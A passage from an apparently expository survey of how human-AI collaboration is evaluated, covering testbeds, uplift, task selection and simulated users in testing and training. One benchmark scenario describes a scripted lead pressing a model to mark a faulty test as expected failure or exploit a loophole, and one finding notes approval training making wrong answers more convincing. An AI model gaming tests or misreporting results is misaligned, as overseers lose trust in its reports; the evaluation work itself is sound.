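All three intervals are above 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the win rates come from users who had helped to make one of the two results they rated. They would have recognised it and may have preferred it for that reason. This possibility matters more for data analysis than for a holiday plan, whose quality depends mostly on the traveller's taste.

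The comparison also favours the team because the autonomous agent received only the opening request, which didn't mention that the user wanted a flat bed. The win rates therefore show that people like being able to add to a request and correct the work as it develops. Some might have been just as happy if they had written a longer request at the start.

Every comparison was against an agent, and no group of users worked without one. The win rates, which are based on ratings, are evidence about what the person adds to the AI. They don't measure uplift, because someone with the same search tools and editor might have planned an equally good trip without an agent. The web application already contains those tools, so an evaluator could measure uplift by switching the agent off for a random half of the sessions.

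A testbed also lets researchers change one feature while keeping the agent the same. Shao and colleagues built a version in which the person and the agent had to take turns, then asked professional travel planners and data analysts to try it alongside the version without turns. For each task, 14 of 20 comparisons favoured the version without turns. The travel planners rated their satisfaction at 3.95 without turns and 3.55 with them. But everyone used the turn-taking version first, so some of the difference may come from practice. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would still arise by chance about 12% of the time.

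### Delivery and quality together

Every session with real people delivered a result, because they made sure the editor contained something by the end. Many simulated sessions delivered nothing, and the quality scores leave those sessions out. The table shows the trip-planning results for two of the four models that Shao and colleagues tested. The last column is the share of sessions that delivered a plan multiplied by the average quality score, so a missing plan counts as zero.

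| Agent | Delivery | Quality of delivered plans | Delivery × quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, autonomous | 0.873 | 0.591 | 0.516 |
| GPT-4o, collaborative | 0.745 | 0.641 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4o, collaborative with situational planning | 0.735 | 0.667 | 0.490 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, autonomous | 0.990 | 0.577 | 0.571 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collaborative | 0.677 | 0.653 | 0.442 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collaborative with situational planning | 0.941 | 0.682 | 0.642 |

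Collaboration raised the quality of delivered plans in every case. With GPT-4o, however, that gain was smaller than the loss in delivery, so a traveller who needed a plan would have done slightly better on average with the autonomous agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collaboration did worse than the autonomous agent until situational planning was added, and then it did better. Most of that improvement came from delivering more plans, since the quality of the delivered plans hardly changed.

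Quality can also rise without any plan getting better. Suppose an autonomous agent delivers ten plans. The eight for easy trips score 0.7 each and the two for hard trips score 0.2 each, so the average is 0.6. If a team produces the same eight plans and nothing for the hard trips, its average is 0.7. A trial that times only the people who finish has the same selection effect.

The delivery measure is crude, because a session counts as delivered if the editor isn't empty. A single line of text would count, although it should then get a low score for quality. About 25% of trips with GPT-4o's collaborative agent ended with no plan, but the agent reached its limit of 30 actions in only 1% of trips, so most of the sessions without a plan must have ended in some other way. The simulated user can end a session, so the model playing the user may have caused some of these failures.

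The designers also influenced how much collaboration could help. In the simulated trips, they gave the user private information, such as a budget limit or a special request about the hotel, and the grading script checked the plan against it. The autonomous agent couldn't ask for this information, so the gain in quality from collaboration partly depends on how much the designers hid. Hiding information is a sensible way to test whether an agent asks good questions, but it doesn't show how often real requests leave out something important.

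### Measuring how the work went

A record of every action lets an evaluator measure the process as well as the result. Shao and colleagues calculate the balance of initiative from the messages. A message shows initiative if it directs the work or helps the two parties reach a shared understanding, for example by asking a concrete question. If p₁ is the person's share of these messages and p₂ is the agent's, then

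H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂)

H is 1 when the two parties send equal numbers of such messages and 0 when one party sends them all. In the London session the user sent six and the agent five, so H was 0.99. In a session on related work the user sent three of the four, so H was 0.81.

H would also be 0.81 if the agent had sent three of the four, so a user who directs every step and one who only answers questions can have the same value. A higher value also isn't always better. Trip planning had the most even initiative, but users were happiest with data analysis, where the agent did most of the coding and people mostly thought of new questions. In the writing task, users often had to give instructions step by step, and initiative was least even and satisfaction lowest.

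A language model labeled which messages showed initiative. Two people also labeled 60 of the messages, and the model's agreement with them, corrected for chance, averaged 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. That may be enough to distinguish a very one-sided session from an even one, but small differences in H mean little.

Labels for specific failures are more useful to a developer. Shao and colleagues read all 150 real sessions and marked what the agent did wrong. They found communication failures in 65% of sessions and failures of situational awareness in 40%, meaning the agent lost track of the state of the work or of what the user had said. In 33% of sessions the agent didn't report progress or say it had finished. In 29% it acted without telling the user first, and in 13% it repeated questions because it had ignored earlier answers.

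These failures are compatible with the high win rates, since a collaborating agent can be annoying and still produce a better plan than one working alone. Some of the failures also depend on the software around the model. An interface that displayed the agent's actions live would partly make up for missing progress reports, without any change to the model. The 65% therefore describes one agent in one interface and isn't a general rate for language models.

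Process measures help most when they explain a result. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) used Collaborative Gym to study why extra teammates can make a team perform worse. They ran 1,482 sessions on 38 archaeology data tasks. The teammates were simulated, and every participant ran on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, with different instructions. One teammate focused on data analysis and the other on interpreting the research question.

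An agent scored 0.71 alone, 0.69 or 0.68 with one teammate, and 0.63 with both. The three-member teams did more work and sent more messages than the two-member teams, so they would have looked like the best collaborators if judged by activity. Judging by the logs, teams may have scored lower because the evidence in the record supported their submitted conclusions less well (0.18 to 0.19, against 0.28 for the agent alone) and because useful suggestions often never reached the final answer.

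Kotalwar and colleagues then had each team write down who knew what and choose which actions needed a particular member's approval. This raised the three-member team's score by 0.13, to about 0.76. The two-member teams gained 0.03 and 0.05, too little to distinguish from noise. The experiment shows that a testbed's coordination rules can change the result by as much as the choice of team. The teammates were copies of one model, so what human experts would add remains untested here.

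*RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, scores the result and the collaboration separately on the same tasks. Across 33 configurations, agents with similar task success could differ in how well they collaborated. An evaluator who needs to know whether an agent keeps its user informed therefore has to measure that directly.

### CentaurEval and its four levels of human help

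Collaborative Gym has no human-alone baseline. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a programming testbed, includes both human-alone and AI-alone baselines. An earlier version was titled *HAI-Eval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, November 2025).

The benchmark has 45 templates, five for each combination of three difficulty levels and three professions: software developer, machine-learning engineer and data scientist. Each template starts from a fairly ordinary programming problem. The designers then add material that tends to make a language model fail, such as vague requirements, diagrams, or old code that suggests the wrong method. They also add repetitive coding or little-known techniques that slow a person down. Software fills in each template with new numbers, names and a business setting, so two participants don't get identical tasks.

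People work in a browser-based version of a popular code editor, with or without GitHub Copilot's agent, and have an hour for each task. They can run a few visible tests, but whether they pass depends on hidden tests. The program must be correct and stay within limits on running time and memory.

The 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with the agent, in a balanced order over two days. Luo and colleagues also ran the agent on 450 fixed tasks from the same templates, once with no help and once with a researcher who could fix only procedural faults. For example, the researcher could install a missing package that the project had listed or choose a free network port, but could not help with the reasoning. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4, the model that participants used.

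| Who did the task | Tasks passed | 95% confidence interval | Tests passed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% | 19% |
| AI with procedural help | 2.89% | 1.70% to 4.88% | 30% |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% | 34% |
| Person and AI together | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% | 50% |

The run with procedural help is a good idea that other testbeds could copy, because it helps separate failures caused by misunderstanding the task from those caused by obstacles such as a missing package. Removing these obstacles raised the pass rate by only about two percentage points, so they explain little of the gap between the agent and the people.

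People passed 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with the agent, an uplift of 12 percentage points. The two intervals overlap, but the same people worked in both conditions, and a test comparing each person's two results gives p = 0.007. That p-value is consistent with 13 people doing better with the agent, two doing worse and 30 doing equally well. The gain was smallest on easy tasks (37% to 43%) and larger on medium ones (13% to 27%) and hard ones (7% to 23%), though each percentage comes from only 30 attempts.

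The agent looks much better in the last column of the table. With procedural help, it passed 30% of the tests for an average task, close to the 34% that people passed alone. It often completed part of a task but almost never finished one. Whether that counts as near-total failure or nearly human performance depends on whether partial work has any value to the user.

The team also used more tokens than the AI alone, about 2.2 million per task against 0.5 million. The extra attempts probably explain little of the team's advantage, because the AI's pass rate on its own stayed below 5% even when the researchers gave it ten tries.

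One participant's session shows what the person and the agent each contributed. The task was a version of a puzzle game in which matching pairs disappear and the remaining pieces fall. The agent first copied the method of an old program in the project, which searched every possible sequence of moves and was far too slow. The participant told it to ignore the old program and remove any pair it could find. This was still too slow, because the new program scanned the whole board after each move. The agent then suggested checking only the rows and columns that had just changed, and wrote about 200 lines of code. The participant found most of the remaining bugs, and the agent fixed them.

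In other sessions, people accepted the agent's first wrong idea, or let it pursue a bad approach for over 40 minutes before looking at the output. Among the 15 best performers, 12 said the agent had suggested a fundamentally different approach, compared with 11 of the other 30. Asking an agent for strategies may have helped the best performers, or better programmers may have been better at recognising a good suggestion.

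### How the choice of tasks affects the result

Luo and colleagues admitted a template to CentaurEval only if Claude Sonnet 4 passed at most 5% of its test versions (one of 20) and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed at most 10% (one of ten). For 42 of the 45 templates, none of the three models passed any version.

The AI-alone score of 0.67% therefore results largely from the admission rule. It confirms that the filter worked, but it doesn't measure the agent's programming ability. The rule also nearly guarantees that the team will beat the AI. If the AI alone passes at most about 5% of the tasks, even a team that failed every task would be at most about 5 points behind.

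The admission test didn't fix the result of the remaining comparison, between the team and the person alone. But the designers influenced that result too, because they aimed for tasks on which a team would do better than a person and added repetitive coding to encourage people to use the agent. The 12-point uplift is real for these tasks, but it doesn't measure how often teamwork helps in ordinary programming.

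An invented example shows how much the selection can matter. A company has 100 tasks waiting, and an agent working alone would solve 80 of them.

| Tasks solved | 80 tasks that the AI can solve alone | 20 tasks that it can't | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Team | 72 | 6 | 78 |

On the 20 tasks that defeat the AI, the team solves 30%, the person alone solves 20%, and the AI alone solves none, so there is synergy. Over all 100 tasks, the team does slightly worse than the AI alone because people sometimes overrule a correct solution. The team's uplift over the person alone is 10 points on the 20 tasks and 26 points on all 100. A company that relied on a benchmark of only those 20 tasks would keep a person on every job, but it would do better to assign people only to the jobs the AI can't do.

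*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 240 tasks that uses the opposite selection rule. The benchmark first gives a model all the facts and lets it work alone, then scores it as a teammate only on the tasks it passed, so that a failure reflects poor teamwork and not a lack of ability. This is a sound way to isolate teamwork, but it rules out synergy, because the AI alone has already passed every scored task and a team can only match it or do worse. Each model also has its own set of scored tasks, and a stronger model's set probably includes harder ones, which complicates comparisons between models.

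Luo and colleagues defend their choice of tasks by arguing that vague requirements, diagrams and undocumented old code are well-known difficulties in real software work. Their participants rated the tasks' realism at 4.07 out of 5. They also want to know whether AI makes people capable of more, rather than whether it makes them faster, and tasks that neither a person nor an AI can easily solve alone are well suited to testing this.

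The last argument is good, as long as nobody reads the result as an average over ordinary work. The evidence that the tasks are realistic is weaker. The participants were 21 on average and had done between one and two internships each, so many had little professional work to compare the tasks with. Some of the difficulty also seems artificial, because real customers may be wordy but don't set out to confuse a language model. One easy task is to count the integers up to a limit whose binary form reads the same in both directions. Luo and colleagues say they made the full description wordier to make it harder for a language model to parse.

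Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that whether a task needs collaboration depends on the model. The published results cover the models that Copilot's agent supported in July 2025, and a newer agent may solve many of the tasks alone. They see this dependence as a way to track which tasks still need collaboration as agents improve. That can work if researchers keep the 45 templates and retest the AI, the people and the teams on them. If they replaced each template as soon as an agent could solve it, the AI-alone score would stay near zero however much the agents improved.

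With statistical adjustment, evaluators don't have to choose tasks by whether the AI fails. The model that Riedl and Weidmann used to separate ability from difficulty can include questions that are easy for AI as well as hard ones. An evaluator could do the same in a testbed by drawing tasks at random from ordinary work and reporting the team's gain at each level of difficulty. The average gain would then apply to that work, and the breakdown by difficulty would show where the person is needed.

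### Newer testbeds with real participants

Building a testbed takes months of programming, which partly explains why so many studies simulate the person. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes a platform that supplies the common parts: chat, shared documents, random assignment, a waiting room that matches participants, and AI agents that can talk and edit. A researcher describes the whole experiment in one text file, so another laboratory can run the same file or change only the group size. Reviewers can also read the exact instructions the agent received, which a summary of the methods often leaves out.

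In Ju and Aral's main example, 2,234 online participants were randomly assigned to produce advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The researchers then tested the advertisements in a live market. How the advertisements performed there doesn't depend on whether the participants liked their partner or their work. In another study, 2,500 people took part in negotiations with different kinds of AI assistance.

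Comparing human-AI pairs with pairs of people shows whether an AI is a better partner than a human would be, which helps a manager decide whether to add a colleague or an agent to a project. Even if both kinds of pair do well, the comparison can't show whether either is better than one person working alone.

Ju and Aral founded the company that develops Pairit, and the studies they cite as validation are their own. They were only starting to give outside laboratories access in September 2026. Pairit has no standard set of tasks, so results from two laboratories are comparable only if both use the same task and settings.

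Smaller studies with real participants show how much a testbed can hold constant. *Human Tool* (2026) compared a system that could call on the person for help, as a tool, with one that couldn't. Both used GPT-4o with the same interface, memory, time limit and number of turns, so any difference in results would most likely come from the requests for help. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026) had 27 people play a colour-matching game with AI agents. The participants first completed a practice level alone, so that they weren't learning the controls while getting used to the agent.

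### A checklist for judging a testbed

Someone deciding whether to trust or use a testbed can check the following:

1. How did the tasks get in? If the designers kept only tasks that AI fails, or only tasks that it passes, the result doesn't apply to ordinary work. Private information that only the user has can favour the team in the same way.
2. Did some people do the tasks alone, and did the AI do them alone? Both baselines should have the tools, time and information that they would have in practice.
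3. Did the AI alone have as many attempts and as much computing power as the AI in the team? If not, the person may be getting credit for extra computation.
4. Who decides whether the result is good? Hidden tests, independent graders or a real market are safer than the opinion of someone who helped to produce it.
5. Do unfinished tasks count? A quality score that leaves them out needs the delivery rate beside it.
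6. Do people agree with the labels behind the process measures, and do those measures predict better results? If nobody has checked, a high score for initiative or communication may have no practical value.
7. Did participants practise first, and did chance decide the order of the conditions?
8. Were the users real people, and do they resemble the people who will use the assistant? A simulated user needs its own validation.
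9. Which models did the researchers test, and could a newer model have trained on the tasks? Luo and colleagues released their 450 fixed tasks, which lets others repeat the test but also lets the tasks end up in training data. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* keeps 80 of its 240 tasks private and reports a separate score for them, so a model that does much better on the public tasks will attract suspicion.

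## Simulated users in testing and training

Trials with people are slow, so many developers test new versions of an assistant with a simulated user, a language model or script that plays the person's part. They can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight and give every version the same tasks, and no one is harmed if an early version behaves badly. Developers also train assistants on simulated conversations, and training requires far more conversations than a trial with people could supply. Both uses depend on how closely results with the simulated user match results with people.

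### How to build a simulated user

In τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service work, a language model plays the customer of an airline or an online shop. The system under test is an agent that can look up and change records in a database. The designers of a test like this have to decide on four things:

1. A hidden goal and private knowledge. The customer's instructions might describe a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, with some conditions. The agent knows only what comes up in the conversation.
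2. A policy for replies. Most designers write an instruction telling a general-purpose model to act as the user. They can also fine-tune a model on messages that real users wrote, or write fixed lines in advance.
3. A stopping rule. The model playing the user ends the conversation when its goal seems met, or the software ends it after a set number of turns.
4. A scored end state. In τ-bench, a program checks whether the final database matches the expected one.

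These decisions affect how hard the test is. In the example of the shop manager whose spreadsheet stored some prices as text, the chatbot never has to ask about the format if the simulated manager mentions it in her opening message. If her instructions leave it out, the chatbot can't learn it by asking her. To test whether the chatbot asks good questions, a designer has to include the fact in the instructions and tell the model playing the manager to reveal it only when asked.

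A simulated user's goals are more realistic when they come from real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to summarise what people wanted in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The simulated user and the models that judged the conversation received the summary, but the assistant did not.

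The rule for when a simulated user stops is also worth checking, because a user that gives up too early makes the agent look worse than it is. This may have happened in some of Collaborative Gym's simulated travel-planning sessions that ended without a plan.

### Fine-tuning on real conversations

Chang and colleagues used ChatBench's thousands of real conversations about exam questions to test a simulator directly. They gave GPT-4o the question and asked it to write a user's first message to the chatbot. After each reply, they asked it to choose an answer if the conversation had settled the question, or otherwise to write the next message.

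They then fine-tuned this simulator on the real conversations. A conversation in which the person sent three messages gave four training examples, one for each message and one for the final answer. They trained on 237 questions and held back the other 159. For each held-back question, they generated ten new conversations and compared the simulated users' accuracy with that of real people using the same chatbot.

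| Way of predicting people's accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, free replies | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Fine-tuning the simulator raised the correlation by 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama. Before fine-tuning, the simulator was worse than running the chatbot alone at predicting which questions people would get right. It rarely reproduced human mistakes, so it gave far too many questions a perfect score. An evaluator who writes a quick prompt for a simulated user may therefore do more work and get a worse estimate than by running the chatbot alone.

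For Llama, the fine-tuned simulator's correlation was only 0.04 higher than that of the chatbot alone. The held-back questions also came from the same five subjects as the training questions, and the simulator had trained on conversations with the same two chatbots. The experiment did not test predictions about a new assistant, which are mostly what a developer needs.

### Real and simulated customers on the same tasks

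In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. To cover a range of difficulty, the researchers had first run each task five times with a simulated customer. They picked three tasks for each number of successes, from zero to five.

The average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with US participants. These averages are close only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Across all difficulty levels, the typical gap was 15.1 percentage points.

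Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the agent may have failed some of the "impossible" tasks through bad luck. Running the simulated customers again on the chosen tasks would have corrected for this. Luck is a less likely explanation for the tasks at 60%. The average over all 115 shop tasks was about 68%, so a rerun would more likely have raised their success rate than lowered it.

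The choice of simulator also affected the same agent's success rate, which was 67.0% on the full set of shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgraded the simulator and the agent at the same time could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

Simulated customers also represented some people better than others. For US participants who spoke Standard American English, the typical gap was 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, it was 20.3 points, and the agent succeeded less often with them (39.4% against 50.6%). A developer who relied on the simulation would have missed that difference because the simulation had only one kind of customer.

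Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24% of those with people. With people, the user was the main source of failure in 62% of cases, for example because they misunderstood something or passed on only part of a request. Someone who read only the simulated failures would spend most of their effort on the agent's execution errors and too little on helping it handle unclear requests.

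In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison that used 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 of the benchmark's airline and shop tasks. They found the simulators too cooperative. Simulated customers gave complete information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to try another approach without complaining. The researchers conclude that this makes the test easier and raises success rates above those measured with people.

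Their measurements suggest that the problem is smaller for an evaluator who wants to estimate success rates than for one who wants realistic conversation. Three separate groups of people did the tasks, so the researchers could also compare people with people. With tasks grouped by difficulty, success rates typically differed by 8.1 points between groups of people and by 9.6 points between people and a GPT-4o simulator. Several other simulators had gaps between 10 and 22 points. For similarity to people in communication style, GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100, while the groups of people scored 87.4 against each other.

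Simulated ratings were less reliable. After each conversation, people and models filled in a survey about the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale for how human-like it seemed and by 18% for overall quality. Stronger models and models built to simulate users were not reliably better. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate chatbot users, scored 62.0 on the researchers' overall similarity index, while the general-purpose GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. Fine-tuning helped in ChatBench, where the training conversations came from the same task, but it may help much less on a different task.

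### Whether the best agent stays the best

A developer choosing between agents can tolerate a simulator that overstates every agent's score by ten points. An error that favours one agent is more serious because it can reverse the ranking. The two τ-bench studies can't show how often this happens, since each tested people with only one agent.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared rankings of nine agents. They started from 351 real sessions in which people worked with an agent to make things such as web apps, games and design files. Six simulators played the same users with the nine agents. A language model labelled each user message after the first, and the labels gave each agent a score:

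satisfaction = (acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) ÷ all labelled reactions

To get a ranking to compare with, the researchers calculated the same score from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The best simulator for this purpose, from an earlier project called SimulatorArena, had a tau of 0.67, and one based on Claude Sonnet 5 had a tau of 0.44. If there were no ties, the first reversed 6 of the 36 pairs that nine agents make, and the second reversed 10.

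The Sonnet 5 simulator was nevertheless the more realistic of the two, scoring higher both on how closely its overall behaviour matched real users' and on how well it kept to each user's goals and requirements. A developer who picked the most realistic simulator would not have got the most accurate ranking, though with only nine agents, a difference of four pairs could be chance.

The replays show a likely reason for some of the reversals. One real user had asked for a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. In the simulation, one agent delivered image files for the logo and banner, while another delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user answered "perfect" to both, so its replies didn't distinguish finished images from instructions for making them. A different simulator wrote messages containing code 3.46 times as often as real users did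 and sometimes told the agent exactly how to fix a bug. Such help makes a weak agent look better than it would with a real user.

The ranking from real users also has weaknesses. It measures satisfaction, not whether the finished app worked. Ending the session counts as a good sign, although some people presumably stop because they have given up. The same language model labelled both the real and the simulated conversations, so any bias it has could make the two rankings agree more than they should.

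Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also evaluated the checks that researchers use to validate simulators. They introduced ten faults into a simulator, for example by changing the user's goal, making it approve broken work or making it favour a particular agent. Three existing sets of checks each detected only five or six faults, and none detected the favouritism. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they designed it after finding these gaps and counted a fault as detected if any one of the set's measures fell reliably.

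Forcing conversations to end early made the simulator look more realistic on some measures. Without this change, its conversations ran longer than those of real users, so ending them early brought their length closer to that of real conversations. An evaluator who only compares averages such as message length and number of turns could wrongly conclude that the change made the simulator more realistic.

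### Scripted partners

A script avoids some of this unpredictability by giving every model the same partner. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* places the model under test in a team of two to five, in which one teammate follows a script and causes a problem. In one task, the model has to write a function without changing the tests, but one of the tests is wrong. The scripted teammate is a technical lead who wants to release the software, and the conversation goes as follows:

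1. The lead asks the model to mark the faulty test as an expected failure.
2. Two other language models label the reply, for example as complying, challenging or hedging.
3. If both label it as complying, the lead makes the change and the model fails the task.
4. Otherwise the lead tries the next fixed line, such as a loophole that leaves the test file unchanged.
5. At the end, a program checks that no test has changed. The model must also have reported the faulty test and must not claim that all tests pass.

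The labels determine which line comes next, so labelling errors could affect the result. Two people labelled a total of 40 sampled messages, and their labels matched the models' on 82.5% of them.

Each model's score covers only the tasks it solved alone, between 129 and 238 of the 240 depending on the model. The results changed little when the researchers estimated every model's score on one common set of tasks, so the different sets probably did not distort the comparison.

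All 18 models scored lower, by between 20 and 47 points, when the scripted teammate caused trouble than when nothing went wrong in the same team. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests that required them to refuse unsafe shortcuts, but they did much worse at negotiation. When they worked alone and could see both sides' needs, they always found the split of supplies that was best for the team. They agreed on that split in 84% of runs with a reasonable teammate, but in only 14% when the teammate applied pressure and threatened to leave.

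This is only indirect evidence about human partners, because the other teammates are language models too. A real colleague might go off script by offering a compromise or explaining why the release is urgent. The benchmark does compare models with people on six tasks, using results from earlier studies of human teams. But those comparisons measure whether models behave as well as people do in a team. They don't measure uplift, which is how a person's work changes when a model joins.

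The failures are still worth looking for in a trial with people. In one task, a team has to work out who caused a car crash, and a teammate who knows an important fact becomes upset and goes quiet. The models named the right driver in only 20% of those runs. If they are equally poor at getting information from a human partner, that would matter in work like the medical trial, where users often left out symptoms. The result may not apply to real users, though, because people who leave out a symptom usually aren't upset and may answer a simple question readily.

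### Training on the result of the conversation

Developers usually train an assistant by scoring one reply at a time. This favours a reply that looks complete over a question, even when asking would lead to a better result three messages later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use simulated users to score a reply by its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. The reward works as follows:

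1. At some point in a conversation, the assistant generates several possible replies.
2. After each one, a simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation for a few turns. The software repeats this several times, because the conversation could develop in different ways.
3. Each continuation receives a score for the task result, such as whether the code passes its tests. The software subtracts a penalty for length and adds a language model's rating of how well the assistant interacted.
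4. The average over the continuations is the reply's reward.
5. Reinforcement learning makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

In symbols, the reward for a reply is

reward = E[task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interaction rating]

where E is the average over the continuations and λ sets the cost of each token. The penalty can't exceed 1, however long the conversation gets.

Suppose the shop manager's chatbot can either send a new formula at once or ask whether any prices are stored as text. The software simulates three continuations of each. After the formula, the totals end up correct in one of the three, for an average task score of 0.33. After the question, they are correct in all three, for a score of 1. If the length penalties are 0.1 and 0.2 and both interaction ratings are 0.5, then

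formula: 0.33 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.73

question: 1 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.30

and training makes the question more likely. A reward based only on how good the next message looked could easily have favoured the formula.

In tests with simulated users on writing, coding and maths tasks, this training improved task performance by 18.5% on average and language models' ratings of interactivity by 46.3%. In a separate study, 201 people used the assistants to write documents. With the trained assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time. The time saving is more useful here because it doesn't depend on people's opinion of the assistant. Nobody in the study wrote without an assistant, so it doesn't measure uplift.

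Simulating the rest of the conversation after every candidate reply takes a lot of computing. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead train a second model, called a critic, to score each turn. They also built ColBench, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code or designs a web page with a simulated partner. The partner is given the intended result, and the agent has to ask for the details. For code, hidden tests determine whether the agent succeeded.

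A single pass or fail at the end of ten turns doesn't reveal which turn helped. The critic therefore gets something the agent never sees, a reference solution to the task. It learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one of which ended with a better result. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the critic's turn scores in the two conversations, training adjusts the scores so that

P(conversation 1 is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S₁ − S₂)))

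matches the actual results as well as possible. Over many pairs, turns that tend to occur in successful conversations get higher scores. The agent then generates several possible replies at each turn, and training makes the ones that the critic scores highly more likely than the ones it scores poorly. The agent has to manage without the reference solution once training is over.

On ColBench, this raised success by about six percentage points over other multi-turn training methods, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model matched or exceeded GPT-4o. These results all come from simulated partners, who always know exactly what they want. Many real customers would change their minds after seeing the first version of a web page, so the gain with people could be much smaller.

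### When the assistant learns the simulator's habits

A simulator's faults do more damage in training than in testing. If simulated users volunteer more information than real users would, a test gives a misleading score, but training can produce an assistant that relies on users to volunteer everything it needs.

Suh and colleagues tested this risk by training copies of the same small assistant, varying only the simulated user. One type of simulator was a general-purpose model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages from real chatbot users. In each case, language models scored whole conversations of up to five turns on a scale from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning made replies that led to high scores more likely.

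Then 283 people used the assistants and chose which they preferred. The assistant trained with the role-playing model had scored higher in its simulated conversations, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points), so the study detected no improvement with real users. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained version 58.1% of the time (±3.8 points), and to the assistant trained with the role-playing model 57.3% of the time.

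Making the role-play more realistic helped somewhat. On WildBench, where language models check replies to real users' requests against a list of requirements, the assistant trained with the plainest role-playing simulator beat the untrained version 55.4% of the time. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised this to 59.9%, and giving the simulator a personality, such as an impatient one, gave 61.3%. The fine-tuned simulator gave 68.4%, and a larger fine-tuned simulator gave 75.0%, while larger role-playing models brought no clear gain.

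These results cover preference and checklists, not what people achieved. The improvements were also largest in open-ended work such as creative writing and editing. In maths and coding, where it is easiest to check whether the user's final result is correct, the two training methods did not differ significantly. Preference can also mislead. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval made wrong answers more convincing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an assistant can adapt to a simulator in ways that don't help people, but weak evidence that a better simulator would raise uplift.

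When Suh and colleagues paired the assistants trained with role-playing simulators with the fine-tuned simulator, they did much worse. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still did well with role-playing simulators it had not been trained with. These results also suggest a simple warning test, in which a developer keeps one or two simulators out of training and tests each new version of the assistant on them. If scores improve only with the simulator used in training, the assistant has probably learned that simulator's habits.

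### Periodic trials with people

Passing that test is not enough, because several simulators can share a fault, such as being too polite or too well informed. A developer therefore also needs regular trials that randomly assign people to the old or new version of the assistant. The tasks should be new to both the assistant and the simulator, and the main measures should be each person's result and the time it took. If the developer wants to claim uplift, a third group must work without the assistant. It makes sense to run such a trial before releasing a version that has had substantial new training, and whenever the simulator has changed.

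Adding the transcripts to the simulator's training data can also correct habits that earlier conversations didn't reveal, as fine-tuning did in ChatBench. The developer should keep some of the new conversations out of the training data and use them to check the updated simulator.

Simulated results can also make a small trial with people more precise. Suppose a simulator has tried 1,000 tasks with the new assistant, and people have done 200 of them, chosen at random. The adjusted estimate of people's success rate is

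P + b × (S_all − S_sample)

where P is people's success rate on the 200 tasks, S_all is the simulator's success rate on all 1,000, and S_sample is its success rate on the 200. The number b says how strongly people's results rise with the simulator's, and the developer can estimate it from the trial. If people succeed on 70%, the simulator succeeds on 84% of the same tasks and 80% of all tasks, and b is 0.5, the estimate is

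70 + 0.5 × (80 − 84) = 68%

The simulator succeeded more often than average on the 200 tasks, so the formula slightly lowers the estimate for people. The formula uses only the difference between two simulated rates, so it doesn't matter that the simulator succeeds too often overall.

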